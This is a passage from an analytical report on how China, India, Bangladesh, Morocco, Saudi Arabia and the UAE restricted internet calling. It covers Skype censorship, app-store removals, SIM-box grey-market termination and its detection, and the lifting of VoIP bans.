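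After reports of censorship in 2006, Skype had said that the program discarded censored messages and did not transmit them anywhere. *Breaching Trust* (Villeneuve, 2008) identified eight TOM servers where the messages were stored, so poorly secured that Villeneuve could download the files and the key to decrypt them. The logs for August and September 2008 contained more than a million entries, which came to 166,766 messages from 44,254 usernames once duplicates were removed. Many concerned the Communist Party, Taiwanese independence or Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement.

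Other logs, going back to August 2007, recorded who had called whom, when and from which internet address, but not what was said. Ordinary Skype users abroad could also end up in the logs if they called or wrote to someone using TOM-Skype.

Villeneuve could not prove that the government used the logs, but TOM had kept messages as innocuous as "123" and a smiley face, which made him suspect that it was targeting particular people. Later versions moved further from censorship towards surveillance. *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China* (Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, 2013) tracked the word lists for 21 months. In the newer versions, TOM had cut the censorship lists to a single entry, while separate lists still triggered reports to its servers without hiding the message from the user.

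A state that wants to monitor its citizens may find a compliant version of a program more useful than a ban. Nobody had to break Skype's encryption or identify its packets in network traffic, and users who believed Skype's assurances had little reason to look for another version.

### The campaign of 2010

On 10 December 2010 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which by then regulated telecommunications, announced a crackdown on "illegal" internet telephony. It asked the public to call a hotline with tips, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Vows Net Phone Crackdown*. The circular named no company and did not define an illegal service, as Fox Business' *Skype Could Be Designated Illegal in China* noted. An unidentified official told the South China Morning Post that only the three big state-controlled carriers could offer internet calls. That would have made Skype illegal,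 but the ministry itself did not say so.

The analysts Wang and Wang (2011) read the campaign as a way to protect the Chinese carriers' revenue. They estimated that voice calls still brought in more than 70 per cent of it, and noted that the ministry had set no timetable.

Skype survived the campaign. TOM-Skype still had about 2.1 million daily users according to 2011 reports, and the joint venture lasted until 2013. The hotline suggests that the ministry was mainly targeting the small companies selling calls to phones. These companies have customers, bank accounts and usually gateways, so an informant can lead officials to them.

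### Removal from the app stores

Microsoft, which had bought Skype in 2011, ended the partnership with TOM in November 2013. Because foreign companies still had to let a Chinese partner run such services, Microsoft chose Guangming Founder, a joint venture between the newspaper Guangming Daily and the Founder Group. Researchers at the University of New Mexico found no added censorship or surveillance in the new partner's version. GreatFire, a group that campaigns against Chinese censorship, found that the program now encrypted calls, chats and sign-in details and sent them directly to Microsoft, according to Firstpost's *Microsoft blocks censorship of Skype in China*. TOM's servers in China no longer collected this data, though Microsoft could still read it.

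By then many people were getting their programs from phone app stores. An iPhone owner could ordinarily install apps only from Apple's store, and Apple could withdraw an app in one country while still offering it elsewhere. Skype had disappeared from Apple's Chinese store by late October 2017. On 21 November Apple confirmed that it had removed several internet calling apps after the Ministry of Public Security notified it that they "do not comply with local law". Meyer (2017), in *Skype Has Disappeared From App Stores in China*, pointed out that it was unclear which law Skype had broken. Chinese Android app stores also dropped Skype, reportedly on orders from the telecommunications regulator (Caixin Global, *Apple Hangs Up on Skype in China*, 2017).

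The official reason was therefore legal compliance, which does not establish the motive. The involvement of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, suggests the motive was surveillance. So does the continued availability of free calls on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. If the government had only wanted to protect the carriers' revenue, it would have had more reason to stop calls on WeChat, which far more people in China used. Still, Skype also sold calls to ordinary phones, and the legal issue may have been compliance with the old licensing rules.

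Whatever the motive, the government no longer had to detect Skype traffic, the problem that Bonfiglio and colleagues had worked on. A filter has to classify every flow on a network, and it will sometimes block the wrong one. An order to an app store names the app, so Apple could comply without knowing which ports Skype used or whether its packets looked random, and without cutting off other calls by mistake. The government needed only a few companies to cooperate, and all of them had business in China to lose.

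Domestic substitutes made the removal easier to sustain. Skype had never been one of China's leading services. Crandall and colleagues put QQ, a chat program from WeChat's owner Tencent, at 190 million users a day when TOM-Skype had 2.1 million. People whose friends were all on QQ or WeChat lost little when Skype disappeared and had no reason to learn how to get round the removal. People who called abroad or wanted to avoid Chinese surveillance lost more. GreatFire's *China listening in on Skype* observed that Tencent, as a Chinese company, had to hand over users' data when the authorities asked. Gulf states have also tried to steer callers towards approved local apps.

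After the removal, people in China could still download Skype for their computers from its own website, and Apple's store kept the version for businesses. Android phones can also install apps from outside a store, if the owner knows how and is willing to change a setting.

Removing an app from a store also does not delete copies that people have already installed. Skype kept working in China after the stores dropped it, and Microsoft described the removal as temporary. But Computerworld's *Apple removes Skype from app store in China* (2017) reported complaints from existing users who could no longer pay for Skype's services through Apple. A copy that receives no updates also tends to stop working eventually as the phone's software and the service change, and someone who buys a new phone may be unable to reinstall the app.

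To disable the installed copies at once, the government would have had to block their traffic or get Microsoft to refuse their sign-ins. Each copy still depended on a service that Microsoft ran, so when the company closed Skype in May 2025, copies everywhere stopped being useful for calls.

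## India and Bangladesh: keeping internet calls off the phone network

China's order to the app stores limited which calling programs people could get. India and Bangladesh put their main controls at the point where an internet call enters the phone network and rings an ordinary telephone. A government that controls this point has to decide who may connect a gateway to the phone network and find anyone who connects one without permission. It can do this without recognising a program's packets or persuading Apple to withdraw an app.

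### India's rule

India banned internet telephony outright until 2002. The state company VSNL had sold internet access since 1995, and private providers could enter the market from 1998, but none could offer calls. The government relaxed the ban on 1 April 2002, according to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India's 2017 recommendations, *Regulatory framework for Internet Telephony*. Internet providers that signed an amended licence could then carry calls between computers anywhere, and from a computer in India to a telephone abroad.

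Internet providers still could not carry a call to or from a telephone in India. Someone in Delhi could use the internet to ring a phone in London but not one in the next street. Later licences also barred providers from giving customers ordinary phone numbers or translating phone numbers into internet addresses. Without a number, a customer could not receive calls from ordinary telephones. SATRC (2012), the council of South Asian telecommunications regulators, surveyed its members in 2011 and reported that Nepal had a similar rule.

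The rule protected revenue from incoming calls and shielded companies that had paid for licences from competition on calls within India. It was also easier to enforce than a filter, at least against lawful businesses. An internet provider could lose its licence for breaking the rule, and it could not reach Indian phones openly unless a phone company agreed to connect it.

From 2006 the government let phone companies offer internet calls without these limits, including calls to Indian phones, but few customers saw such a service. TRAI thought the phone companies did not want to undercut their own, more profitable calls. In 2008 it advised the government to let internet providers connect to Indian phones as well, but the government refused. The phone companies had argued that they paid far more to enter the market than internet providers did. A nationwide licence cost 16.58 billion rupees at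 the time, and its holders also paid higher levies and had built the networks.

The rule raised businesses' costs and limited how their employees could make calls. Verizon (2016), whose Indian subsidiary sold communications services to companies, told the regulator that many call centres ran separate equipment for foreign and Indian callers. The alternative was expensive software that kept the two kinds of call apart on one system. Employees could not call an Indian phone from a program on their laptops, and a conference call could not include both people on the company's internal network and people on Indian phones. Verizon had an obvious interest in changing the rule, but these costs and limits follow directly from the licence terms.

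The rule restricted where internet calls could go, but people made more of the calls it allowed. The VON Coalition counted 39 million minutes of calls from Indian computers to phones between June and August 2005, slightly fewer than in the three months before. In the first quarter of 2017, 16 providers reported 258 million outgoing minutes, according to TelecomLead's *TRAI guidelines on Internet telephony business in India*. The two counts may not cover quite the same services, but that would not easily explain a sixfold rise.

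### From the 2016 consultation to the 2018 decision

TRAI reopened the question in June 2016 and received comments from 34 companies and other interested parties. Much of the dispute was now among the phone companies, over whether one could offer internet calls to a customer who was online through a competitor's network.

Opponents relied on a sentence in their licences about delivering voice "over Licensee's network". They also warned that if customers could connect from anywhere, every long-distance call would begin as a local one and escape the long-distance charge. They said revenue from that charge paid for the lines and masts that reached each customer, and that messaging apps were already reducing it. Supporters cited the next sentence of the licence, which said that a phone company could "also" provide internet telephony. The licence defined internet telephony as carrying messages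 over the public internet, and it defined the internet as a global system.

The dispute had already kept one company out of the market. It had a licence for Mumbai and its own block of phone numbers, but other phone companies would connect only its fixed-line calls. They said the government had not defined internet telephony clearly enough for them to sign an agreement on it. A competitor could therefore keep internet calls off its network by declining to sign, without blocking any internet traffic.

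TRAI sided with the companies that wanted to offer calls over any internet connection. It reasoned that a service confined to one company's own network would not be internet telephony. It expected growing data sales to make up for lost voice revenue, though it gave no figures. But it did not repeat its 2008 advice to let internet providers connect to Indian phones under their existing licences. It thought they could buy a phone licence instead. A nationwide one now cost 150 million rupees, less than a hundredth of the old price, and a licence to resell service on another company's network cost half that.

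On 19 June 2018 the government accepted most of this. Phone companies could now let customers make internet calls over any provider's connection. Calls to Indian numbers from customers abroad still had to enter through a licensed international gateway, and the international fee still applied. A company that could not ensure this had to switch the service off for customers abroad, according to *The age of Internet Telephony has officially arrived* (2018), a note by the law firm Khaitan & Co. Call records also had to include the caller's internet address.

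India's government hesitated to let internet calls use fixed-line numbers, which are tied to a district, because it doubted that anyone could stop customers from using them elsewhere. In July 2018, the regulator, TRAI, replied in *Regulatory framework for Internet Telephony* that the recorded internet address would reveal a customer's location. It also said that no phone company had yet launched the new service.

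By then Indian phone companies were selling unlimited calls for very little, so they had less domestic revenue to protect. That probably made it easier for the government to relax the rule for calls within India. The government kept the licensed gateway and the fee for international calls, and a fee on incoming calls makes grey-market termination profitable.

### How a foreign call becomes a local one

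Grey-market termination means bringing international calls into a country over the internet and delivering them as local calls, without a licence and without paying the international fee. *Boxed Out* (Reaves, Shernan and colleagues, 2015) describes how it usually works. Suppose a woman in London rings her brother's mobile in Dhaka.

1. Her phone company hands the call to a wholesaler that offers a low price for Bangladesh. The wholesaler may pass it to another.
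2. One of these companies turns the call into packets and sends them over the internet to a SIM box in Bangladesh, bypassing the licensed international gateway. A SIM box is a gateway holding many mobile SIM cards.
3. The SIM box picks a card that is free and uses it to dial the brother's number as a new, local call.
4. When he answers, the box joins the two calls so that brother and sister can talk.
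5. The mobile network records a call from one of its own customers and charges the SIM card the local rate. Nobody pays the international fee.

The brother sees an unfamiliar local number on his screen, and the sound may be poor. His sister has no reason to suspect that her call went through a SIM box, and her phone company may not know either. A SIM box owner can also sell calls directly to callers through prepaid cards, whose access number leads to the box.

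SIM boxes are ordinary commercial products that companies use, with a phone company's permission, to connect an office's internet phones to a mobile network. Small ones hold a single SIM card and large ones hold hundreds. An illegal operation can spend up to $200,000 on equipment. Some owners keep all the cards in one place and the radios in another, so inspectors who trace a call to a radio may not find the cards there.

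A busy SIM box also worsens service for other customers, because it can take up most of the capacity of a mobile mast, which may be able to handle only a few dozen calls at once.

### Bangladesh's stalled licences

People in Bangladesh had used internet calls extensively for about two years when the regulator, the BTRC, announced in January 2004 that it would legalise and license them. According to Biggs, the government agreed to open the market in four areas, including Dhaka and Chittagong, but only after building the common monitoring platform that the state operator, BTTB, wanted. Interest groups used political influence to delay the platform, and BTTB had to rework it. In October 2006 the regulator tried to issue licences without the platform, but the High Court halted the process.

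For nearly three years, Bangladesh had promised legal internet calls without licensing anyone to sell them, while BTTB used the technology for its own international traffic. By early 2009 internet calls made up more than half of all overseas traffic. Some of these may have been BTTB's own, so they cannot all be counted as illegal. But private companies had no lawful way to enter the business, and the delay protected whoever was already in it. Biggs does not name the interest groups, so it is unclear whether they were the ones who benefited.

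A 2007 policy eventually set out a lawful route for internet calls, requiring them, like all other calls, to pass through licensed gateways. By the time of the SATRC survey, 40 internet providers held licences for internet telephony. They could set their own prices for calls among their customers, but a call to an ordinary phone had to go through a domestic gateway, and an overseas call through an international one as well. They had to charge the same prices as the phone companies for overseas calls, so they could not compete with the grey market on price. The regulator was still considering their request for separate prices.

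The grey market still existed nineteen years after that policy. In July 2026 the regulator fined all four mobile operators after identifying 8,682 SIM cards used for illegal termination, according to The Daily Star's *BTRC fines four mobile operators Tk 8.68cr over illegal VoIP SIMs* (2026). The fine was 10,000 taka per card, which came to 59.3 million taka for Robi, 18.8 million for Banglalink, 6.8 million for the state-owned Teletalk and 1.8 million for Grameenphone. The total was about $710,000, based on the conversion in Pham's *Bangladesh regulator fines operators over illegal VoIP SIM use*.

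These fines show that licensed networks supplied the cards, but not that anyone at those companies took part. Someone running a SIM box can buy cards from the same shops as any other customer. The number of cards also doesn't show the volume of illegal calls, since the owner may discard a card after a few calls or use it for months. Naya Diganta's *ওটিটি অ্যাপের আড়ালে রাজস্ব ফাঁকির নতুন কৌশল* reported the same month that raids were still turning up SIM cards and gateways, but that some of the trade was moving to app-based systems that the regulator found harder to detect.

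### Finding a SIM box

The simplest way for an operator to find a SIM box is to call one of its own phones from abroad and check the number that appears. If it is a local mobile number, the call came through a SIM box, and the operator can cancel the SIM card. But a test call finds a box only if a wholesaler routes the call there. Reaves and colleagues point out that the method misses boxes whose owners sell calls only through prepaid cards.

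Call records cover every SIM card on a network. A card in a SIM box may make calls all day from one spot, and it rarely serves the same caller twice. Few ordinary customers behave like this, but software that searches the records for this pattern will also flag those who do. To avoid detection, SIM box owners rotate their cards so that none is used too heavily or stays in one place, and some boxes can change the identifying number that every mobile device reports to the network.

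Reaves and colleagues looked for the damage that the internet does to sound, which is harder to disguise. Some packets arrive late or not at all. The SIM box fills each gap with silence or a repeat of the last piece of sound it received, then passes the result to the mobile network. The researchers wrote a program, Ammit, to detect these silences and repeats at the mobile mast. Ordinary mobile calls also lose pieces of sound between the phone and the mast, but the mast can detect which pieces are missing, so Ammit ignores them.

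To find inserted silence, Ammit measures the energy of the sound in windows of 10 milliseconds:

Eₙ = Σ [x(i) · w(n − i)]²

Here x(i) is one sample of the sound, and w gives less weight to samples at the edges of the window. Ammit counts a lost packet when the energy drops almost to the lowest level in the call and rises again within 40 milliseconds. Natural pauses in speech last at least about 50 milliseconds. Repeated sound leaves a different trace. The repetition method the researchers studied copies 20-millisecond pieces, which creates a pattern at 50 cycles a second, well below the pitch of a human voice.

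In the main test, the researchers played 100 recordings of about 30 seconds each from a computer in Thailand, over the internet, to a real SIM box in their American laboratory. The SIM box placed the calls through a small mobile mast that the researchers controlled. For comparison, they played the same recordings into an ordinary mobile phone. Ammit detected 87 per cent of the SIM-box calls and flagged none of the ordinary ones.

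They also simulated calls at different rates of packet loss and grouped them into SIM cards with 20 calls each. Ammit flagged a card if at least a quarter of its calls looked suspicious. The results depended heavily on the quality of the internet connection. The last three columns give the share of SIM-box cards that Ammit caught, for two ways of encoding the sound (G.711 and GSM-FR):

| Packets lost | G.711, gaps filled with silence | GSM-FR, gaps filled with silence | GSM-FR, gaps filled by repetition |
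|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 1% | 43% | 28% | 100% |

An owner with a good connection could therefore escape detection much of the time by turning repetition off, though calls would sound somewhat worse. Reaves and colleagues thought good connections would be too expensive, and cited a price of $200,000 a month for a gigabit line in Kenya. That figure exaggerates the cost, because 100 simultaneous calls would use only a hundredth of the line's capacity, even at a generous 100 kilobits a second each. Connections have also improved in many countries since 2015, so the low loss rates in the bottom row are more relevant now.

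False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using Ammit on its own. In the simulation it wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of ordinary customers' cards. On a network with a million lawful customers, that would affect 10,000 customers, more than the number of cards behind the Bangladeshi fines of 2026. The test with the real SIM box produced no false alarms, but it included only 100 ordinary calls, so the true rate could still have been as high as 3 per cent. The researchers suggested letting customers restore a cancelled card by proving their identity. An operator could also use Ammit to choose which cards to investigate, and cancel a card only if call records or a test call confirmed the suspicion.

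### What the price gap pays for

Detection matters to the owner of a SIM box only as a cost, to set against the profit from each minute. An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how the two compare. Suppose the official fee for an incoming call is 6 cents a minute. The SIM box pays 1 cent for the local call and another cent for its internet connection, new cards and other running costs. Avoiding the official route therefore saves 4 cents, which the owner splits equally with the foreign company that sends the calls. The box carries 20,000 minutes a day, and a raid costs the owner $20,000 in equipment and cards. What the owner keeps from one raid to the next is

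profit = ½ × (F − C) × M × D − K

where F is the official fee, C the cost of delivering a minute through the box, M the minutes a day, D the number of days between raids and K the loss in each raid.

| Official fee per minute | Days between raids | Owner's margin per minute | Earned between raids | Left after a raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | 100 | 2 cents | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 6 cents | 50 | 2 cents | $20,000 | $0 |
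| 4 cents | 100 | 1 cent | $20,000 | $0 |
| 3 cents | 100 | 0.5 cents | $10,000 | −$10,000 |

Cutting the fee by a third does as much here as doubling the number of raids. It also affects every box at once, including those inspectors would never have found. Raids partly undo their own effect, because when some boxes close, the operators of the rest can charge more for a service that foreign companies still want. At an official fee of 2 cents, there would be no profit left to share, and the business would stop without any raids.

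The example also suggests why a mobile operator might not look hard for SIM boxes. If the box spreads its traffic over 100 cards, each card brings the network $2 a day in local charges. After 41 days, those charges would equal the Bangladeshi fine of about $82 a card. The operator may also lose its share of the international fee, but only on calls to its own customers. If the brother in Dhaka uses a different network from the SIM card, one company collects the local charge and another loses the fee.

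Whether a government gains from cutting the fee depends on how much traffic it has already lost. Suppose 20 million minutes arrive each month and half of them illegally avoid the fee. A fee of 6 cents a minute then brings in $600,000. If a cut to 4 cents brought all the calls back, revenue would rise to $800,000. But if only a tenth of the traffic had been avoiding the fee, the same cut would reduce revenue from $1.08 million to $800,000, and the government would do better to keep the fee high and tolerate some evasion. In this example, the cut raises revenue only if more than a third of the traffic avoids the fee, not counting any new calls that the lower price attracts.

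In its 2006 submission to the US Trade Representative, the VON Coalition supported further consideration of a plan for India that would help address the grey market by removing the difference between domestic and international termination fees. Its members would have gained from cheaper access to Indian phones, but the calculation does not depend on who presents it. However, a lower fee cannot bring back callers who have stopped using the phone network. If the brother and sister both install WhatsApp, their call needs no SIM box because there is no termination fee to avoid.

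## Morocco and Saudi Arabia: bans that were withdrawn

The gateway controls that India and Bangladesh used cannot stop a call between two WhatsApp users. In early 2016 Morocco's phone companies were blocking calls made inside such apps, with the regulator's support, but they restored the service that autumn. Saudi Arabia blocked its first calling app in 2013 and allowed many calling apps in 2017. Panama's Supreme Court had ended the ban there, but no court ended these two, and officials in both countries said little about why they had changed their minds.

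### Morocco enforces an old rule

Morocco's three mobile operators, Maroc Telecom, Meditel and Inwi, began blocking calls in apps such as WhatsApp, Skype and Viber in late 2015, according to Oxford Business Group. By 5 January 2016 users had noticed that the calls no longer worked on mobile connections. Switching operators did not help, because all three blocked the calls.

The regulator, ANRT, justified the block on 7 January by saying that only licensed operators could carry telephone calls to customers, and the companies behind the apps had no licence. A telecommunications law from the 1990s required a licence for telephone services, and in 2004 ANRT had decided that these included internet calls. Freedom House's *Morocco* notes that ANRT had not enforced the decision before. In *Morocco's ban on VoIP calls*, Laidi pointed out that the law defined telephone service as carrying voice over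 a switched public network. Read strictly, that definition excludes calls sent as packets, though Laidi thought either reading defensible.

ANRT also mentioned the revenue that operators lost to free calls. El Yaakoubi reported in *Morocco suspends mobile internet voice calls* that call volumes had been falling, especially for international calls. Millions of Moroccans live abroad, and whenever one of them called home on WhatsApp instead of the phone network, a Moroccan operator lost a termination fee.

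The state had its own interest in this revenue because it owned 30 per cent of Maroc Telecom, and the royal family's holding company owned Inwi. Etisalat, an Emirati company, held 53 per cent of Maroc Telecom. Some observers attributed the ban to Etisalat because the United Arab Emirates also restricted internet calls. But they were guessing from ownership, and Meditel, an affiliate of the French company Orange, blocked the calls too.

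Accounts differ on how far the block reached. At first, calls still worked over Wi-Fi at least some of the time. About a month later, The Moroccan Times reported that the operators had extended the block to home connections. Psiphon, which makes a free tool for getting round internet blocks, reported that the operators lifted the block after a month, reimposed it on 26 February, and by about 10 March were allowing calls over Wi-Fi but not on mobile connections. The mobile block affected far more people, since Morocco had 13 million mobile internet subscribers and 1.8 million on fixed lines, according to Financial Afrik's *Blocage de la voix IP au Maroc* (2016).

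### The boycott, the lawsuit and the VPNs

The blogger Amine Ragheb posted a video asking Moroccans to switch off their phones on 16 and 17 January. The video had 484,000 views by the second day of the boycott, according to Global Voices' *Moroccans protest ban of VoIP calls including WhatsApp, Viber, Facebook and Skype* (2016). One commenter thought people could not do without their phones and suggested that everyone move to one operator and bankrupt the other two.

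Far fewer people signed up than watched the video. Morocco World News reported that 24,000 people had confirmed on Facebook that they would take part. Maroc Telecom alone had about 18 million mobile customers, so even if all 24,000 had been its customers, only one in 750 would have switched off. The boycott is unlikely to have cost the operators much money.

The operators' reputation suffered more. In a separate campaign, they lost over 100,000 Facebook likes in 48 hours, according to Techdirt's *Moroccan Telcos Block Free VoIP Calls To Protect Their Bottom Lines*. Inwi also withdrew as sponsor of a Moroccan web awards event after several candidates pulled out. *Rabat Court to Hear Case Against ANRT VoIP Blockage* (Calcuttawala, 2016) described the withdrawal as a protest against ANRT, but this is hard to believe because Inwi was blocking the calls itself.

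A mobile user in the eastern city of Oujda sued ANRT. Calcuttawala dates the suit to March, and Oxford Business Group dates it to April. The user's lawyer argued that the ban existed to protect Maroc Telecom. ANRT replied that only the operators could sue, because only they had a contractual relationship with it. But the operators had no reason to sue, since they had complained in a joint statement of the "negative impact" of free calls on their industry.

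The Oujda court ruled in mid-September that it had no jurisdiction, and the case moved to Rabat, where a hearing was set for 18 October. Internet calls started working again on 24 October. The suit was still pending in early November, so no judgment had forced ANRT to act, though ANRT may have wanted to avoid one.

Meanwhile, people could get round the block with a VPN. Psiphon reported that use of its tool in Morocco tripled in the first week and then doubled every week, peaking at 15 times the earlier level. At that rate, it would have reached that peak in the fourth week, about when Psiphon says the operators first relented.

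Psiphon concluded that such tools had made the block nearly obsolete. It had an interest in saying so, and it published usage only as multiples of the level before the ban, without user counts. If 2,000 people had used the tool before the ban, the peak was 30,000, a tiny share of the country's mobile internet users; if 200,000 had, it was three million. The figures show that evasion grew quickly, but not what share of callers managed it.

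### What the ban did for Maroc Telecom

Maroc Telecom's accounts give some idea of whether the ban brought back paid calls. The table shows how its mobile revenue in Morocco changed from a year earlier.

| Period | Internet calls on mobile | Change in mobile revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2016 | Blocked for most or all of the period | −3.1% |
| All of 2016 | Blocked until late October, apart from any pause | −1.1% |
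| 2017 | Allowed | −5.5% |
| 2018 | Allowed | +4.7% |

The ban did not produce a quick recovery. In its *H1 2016 Consolidated Results* (2016), Maroc Telecom attributed the fall partly to a decline in incoming international traffic, which the ban should have restored. Evasion could explain this, but so could calls over Wi-Fi or people abroad sending messages instead of calling. Prices fell by 23 per cent over the same period while usage rose by only 14 per cent, so competition probably hurt the company more than the apps did.

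Revenue in the second half of 2016 must have been slightly higher than a year earlier, because The National's *Maroc Telecom 2016 revenue gets boost from Africa business but profit flat* reported a smaller fall for the whole year. Revenue dropped faster after the ban ended. ITWeb Africa put mobile revenue for 2017 at 13.33 billion dirhams, about 780 million dirhams ($80 million) less than in 2016. Maroc Telecom's presentation to analysts, *2017 Annual Results*, mentioned an "impact of VoIP liberalization" that had slowed noticeably by the end of 2017.

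The $80 million is only a rough guide to what the ban was worth to Maroc Telecom. Falling prices may account for part of it, but mobile internet revenue rose by 53 per cent in 2017, which hid some of the loss on calls. Maroc Telecom's *2018 Consolidated Results* (2019) reported growth again in 2018, with mobile revenue back to within about 1 per cent of its 2016 level. Internet calls evidently hurt the company for about a year before it adapted.

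### The $320 million estimate

The best-known figure for the cost of the ban to Morocco comes from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, put it at $320 million. West had no data on what Moroccan businesses lost. The figure comes from a formula used for any country that blocked free apps nationwide:

loss = G × (d ÷ 365) × 0.0023 × (1 + 1.54)

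Here G is the country's annual GDP, d is the number of days the block lasted, and 0.0023 is the share of GDP that West attributed to free apps. The 1.54 is a multiplier for knock-on effects in the rest of the economy. With a GDP of $110 billion and a 182-day block, the direct loss is $126 million and the knock-on loss is $194 million, which add up to West's total.

The 182 days run from 1 January to 30 June 2016, the end of West's study period. The $320 million estimate therefore covers only part of the ban, because calls did not resume until 24 October, though later reports often gave it as the cost of the whole ban. Extending the same formula to that date gives about $520 million.

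A more serious problem is that West treated the 0.23 per cent as a part of GDP that would disappear when a government blocked the apps. The figure comes from *The Attention Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Oh, 2016), which used the time Americans spend on free internet services to estimate their consumer surplus, the value they get from the services beyond what they pay. Brynjolfsson and Oh measured this surplus because GDP leaves it out.

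The 0.23 per cent was also the gain's annual growth, not its full size, and it covered all free services, including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Treating the annual growth as the full gain makes West's estimate too low, while including all those services makes it too high, because Moroccans lost only the calls. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. An American average is also a poor guide to Morocco, where fewer people were online but many had relatives abroad to call.

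The multiplier accounts for three fifths of the total. It comes from a 2009 study, which found that each internet job in the United States supported about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. West applied this jobs ratio to the value of free services. The formula also assumes that nobody used a VPN, switched to Wi-Fi or paid for an ordinary call instead. Paid calls would have added to measured GDP, because the operator's revenue counts towards it.

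West called the estimate conservative because it left out lost taxes and damage to investors' confidence. Those losses may have been real, and the ban did cause problems for Moroccan entrepreneurs who used internet calls to talk to clients abroad, but the formula measures neither. The $320 million figure depends on West's assumptions, and one could defend a much smaller or larger number equally well.

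### Restored before the climate conference

Brookings published the estimate on 6 October 2016. Around 20 October ANRT's director lost his job, in circumstances that remain unclear. On 24 October users found that the calls worked again. Global Voices' *Morocco Unblocks VoIP Applications Ahead of UN Climate Conference* (2016) reported that ANRT had not yet explained the change. On 3 November ANRT ordered the operators by letter to restore the calls fully, according to SAMENA Council's *Morocco lifts ban on mobile internet voice calls* (2016). The United Nations climate conference opened in Marrakesh on 7 November.

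ANRT finally gave its reasons on 4 November, in a statement quoted in Reuters' *You Can Make Skype Calls in Morocco Again* (2016). The regulator said it had assessed the national and international markets and the legal context, and had considered the need "to develop a sector that benefits customers". The statement is vague enough to fit almost any motive, and the quoted passage doesn't mention the protests or the conference.

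The conference is the best explanation for the timing. Thousands of foreign delegates and journalists were about to arrive and would have been unable to call home on WhatsApp. Many Moroccans expected the ban to return once the visitors had left, and one complained online that 30,000 foreigners counted for more than 30 million Moroccans, but the ban did not return. In January 2018 Analysys Mason's *Bundling OTT voice services could help operators in the Middle East* still listed Morocco as allowing the calls, so the government must have had some reason beyond avoiding two weeks of embarrassment.

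Public anger is the most likely of the other causes. It was well documented and lasted for months, and Reuters described the reversal as a response to it. But ANRT had resisted the protests since January, so they probably mattered more once the conference gave them a foreign audience. The evidence that the Brookings report contributed is weaker. The report came out less than three weeks before the calls returned, and Brookings' *Morocco reverses app ban after internet shutdowns report* drew attention to the sequence, but no official is on record as acting on the report.

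The king appoints the head of ANRT, so the director's dismissal may mean that the decision to lift the ban came from above the regulator, though this too is inferred from dates. Evasion and disappointing revenue would have made the ban less worth defending, but apart from Psiphon's own claim there is little evidence that either ended it.

### Saudi Arabia allows some apps

Saudi Arabia's telecommunications regulator, CITC, blocked Viber in June 2013. According to Silicon Republic's *Saudi Arabia ends ban on phone calls made through messaging apps* (2017), the government was wary of secure internet communication. By 2016 the restrictions also covered calls in WhatsApp, Skype and Facebook Messenger. Local reports quoted by West attributed the restrictions mainly to the operators' lost revenue, much of which came from the country's millions of foreign workers calling their families abroad.

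On 13 September 2017 the communications minister, Abdullah Al Sawaha, who also chaired the regulator, CITC, announced that the ban would end within a week. Analysys Mason dates its end to November 2017, but CITC lifted it at midnight at the start of Thursday 21 September, according to its own statement, quoted in Zawya's *Saudi lifts ban on internet calling applications*. Analysys Mason recorded Saudi operators as still blocking calls in January 2018, and understood that they were discussing with CITC how to make money from the calls.

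CITC allowed only apps that met its requirements, which its spokesman said included FaceTime, Skype, Snapchat, Telegram, Line and Tango. Reuters reported in *Saudi lifts ban on WhatsApp calls, but will censor them* (2017) that on the first morning Viber still seemed to be blocked and WhatsApp calls worked only over Wi-Fi. The limit on WhatsApp was significant because it was the most popular app of its kind in a survey that summer of 4,500 smartphone users in Saudi Arabia and four other countries in the region, used by at least 69 per cent of respondents in each country.

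An approved app had to have clear procedures for handling users' personal data, remove content that broke Saudi law and cooperate with CITC in emergencies. Global Voices' *Saudi Arabia eases restrictions on messaging apps* (2017) found it unclear how the newly allowed apps met these conditions. Firstpost's *Saudi government to lift ban on calls made through smartphone apps* quotes the spokesman as saying on television that nobody could use a calling app "without monitoring and censorship" by CITC. That is hard to reconcile with the approval of FaceTime, because Apple encrypts those calls so that nobody between the two phones can listen in. Perhaps the spokesman meant only that CITC could see which apps people used and block them.

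Saudi officials explained their decision more clearly than ANRT had. The government was trying to make the economy less dependent on oil, whose price had fallen, and presented the end of the ban as part of that reform. It expected internet calls to cut costs and help online businesses grow, especially in media and entertainment. In Argaam's *Saudi lifts ban on voice, video call apps from tomorrow* (2017), the CITC spokesman added that operators should rely more on data revenue, as operators elsewhere were doing.

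The documents therefore support business cost as at least the official reason for lifting the ban in Saudi Arabia, whereas in Morocco this cause has to be inferred. They also suggest that the Saudi government had accepted the decline of voice revenue. The size of that decline is harder to establish. Reuters' *Saudi lifts ban on internet calling apps such as Skype, WhatsApp* (2017) forecast that the change would hurt the three main operators, but a fair test would need their income from international calls before and after September 2017. West's estimate that the 2016 restrictions cost Saudi Arabia $465 million in 45 days does not help, because it comes from the same formula as the Moroccan figure.

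There is less evidence for the other causes. Analysys Mason observed that more customers across the region were getting round such blocks, but gave no figure for Saudi Arabia. Saudis complained online that WhatsApp calls still did not work, but no campaign on the scale of Morocco's seems to have preceded the decision. The government may also have wanted to look open to foreign investors, which would fit its reform programme, but this is again an inference.

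Both governments could still block calls. In Saudi Arabia, CITC could block an app if it found that the app no longer met its conditions, and it kept some apps blocked on those grounds from the first day. In Morocco, ANRT ended the ban with letters to three companies, but the law requiring a licence for telephone services stayed in force. As before 2016, Moroccans could make internet calls because ANRT chose not to apply its 2004 decision.

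## The United Arab Emirates: a ban that has lasted

Residents of the United Arab Emirates can send messages and photographs on WhatsApp, but calls in the same app normally fail. They can lawfully make internet calls only with apps that the telecommunications regulator has approved. The regulator published its first policy on internet calls in 2006, years before Morocco enforced its old rule or Saudi Arabia blocked Viber, and kept restricting them long after both countries had eased their restrictions.

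### Two licensed operators

A 2003 telecommunications law requires a licence for telephone service and other regulated activities. The regulator was then called the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority (TRA) and is now the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA). The second version of the TRA's *Regulatory Policy Voice Over Internet Protocol* (2009) covered every service or technology that carries voice by internet protocol, so it applied to calls between two computers, which India had allowed since 2002, as well as calls to phones.

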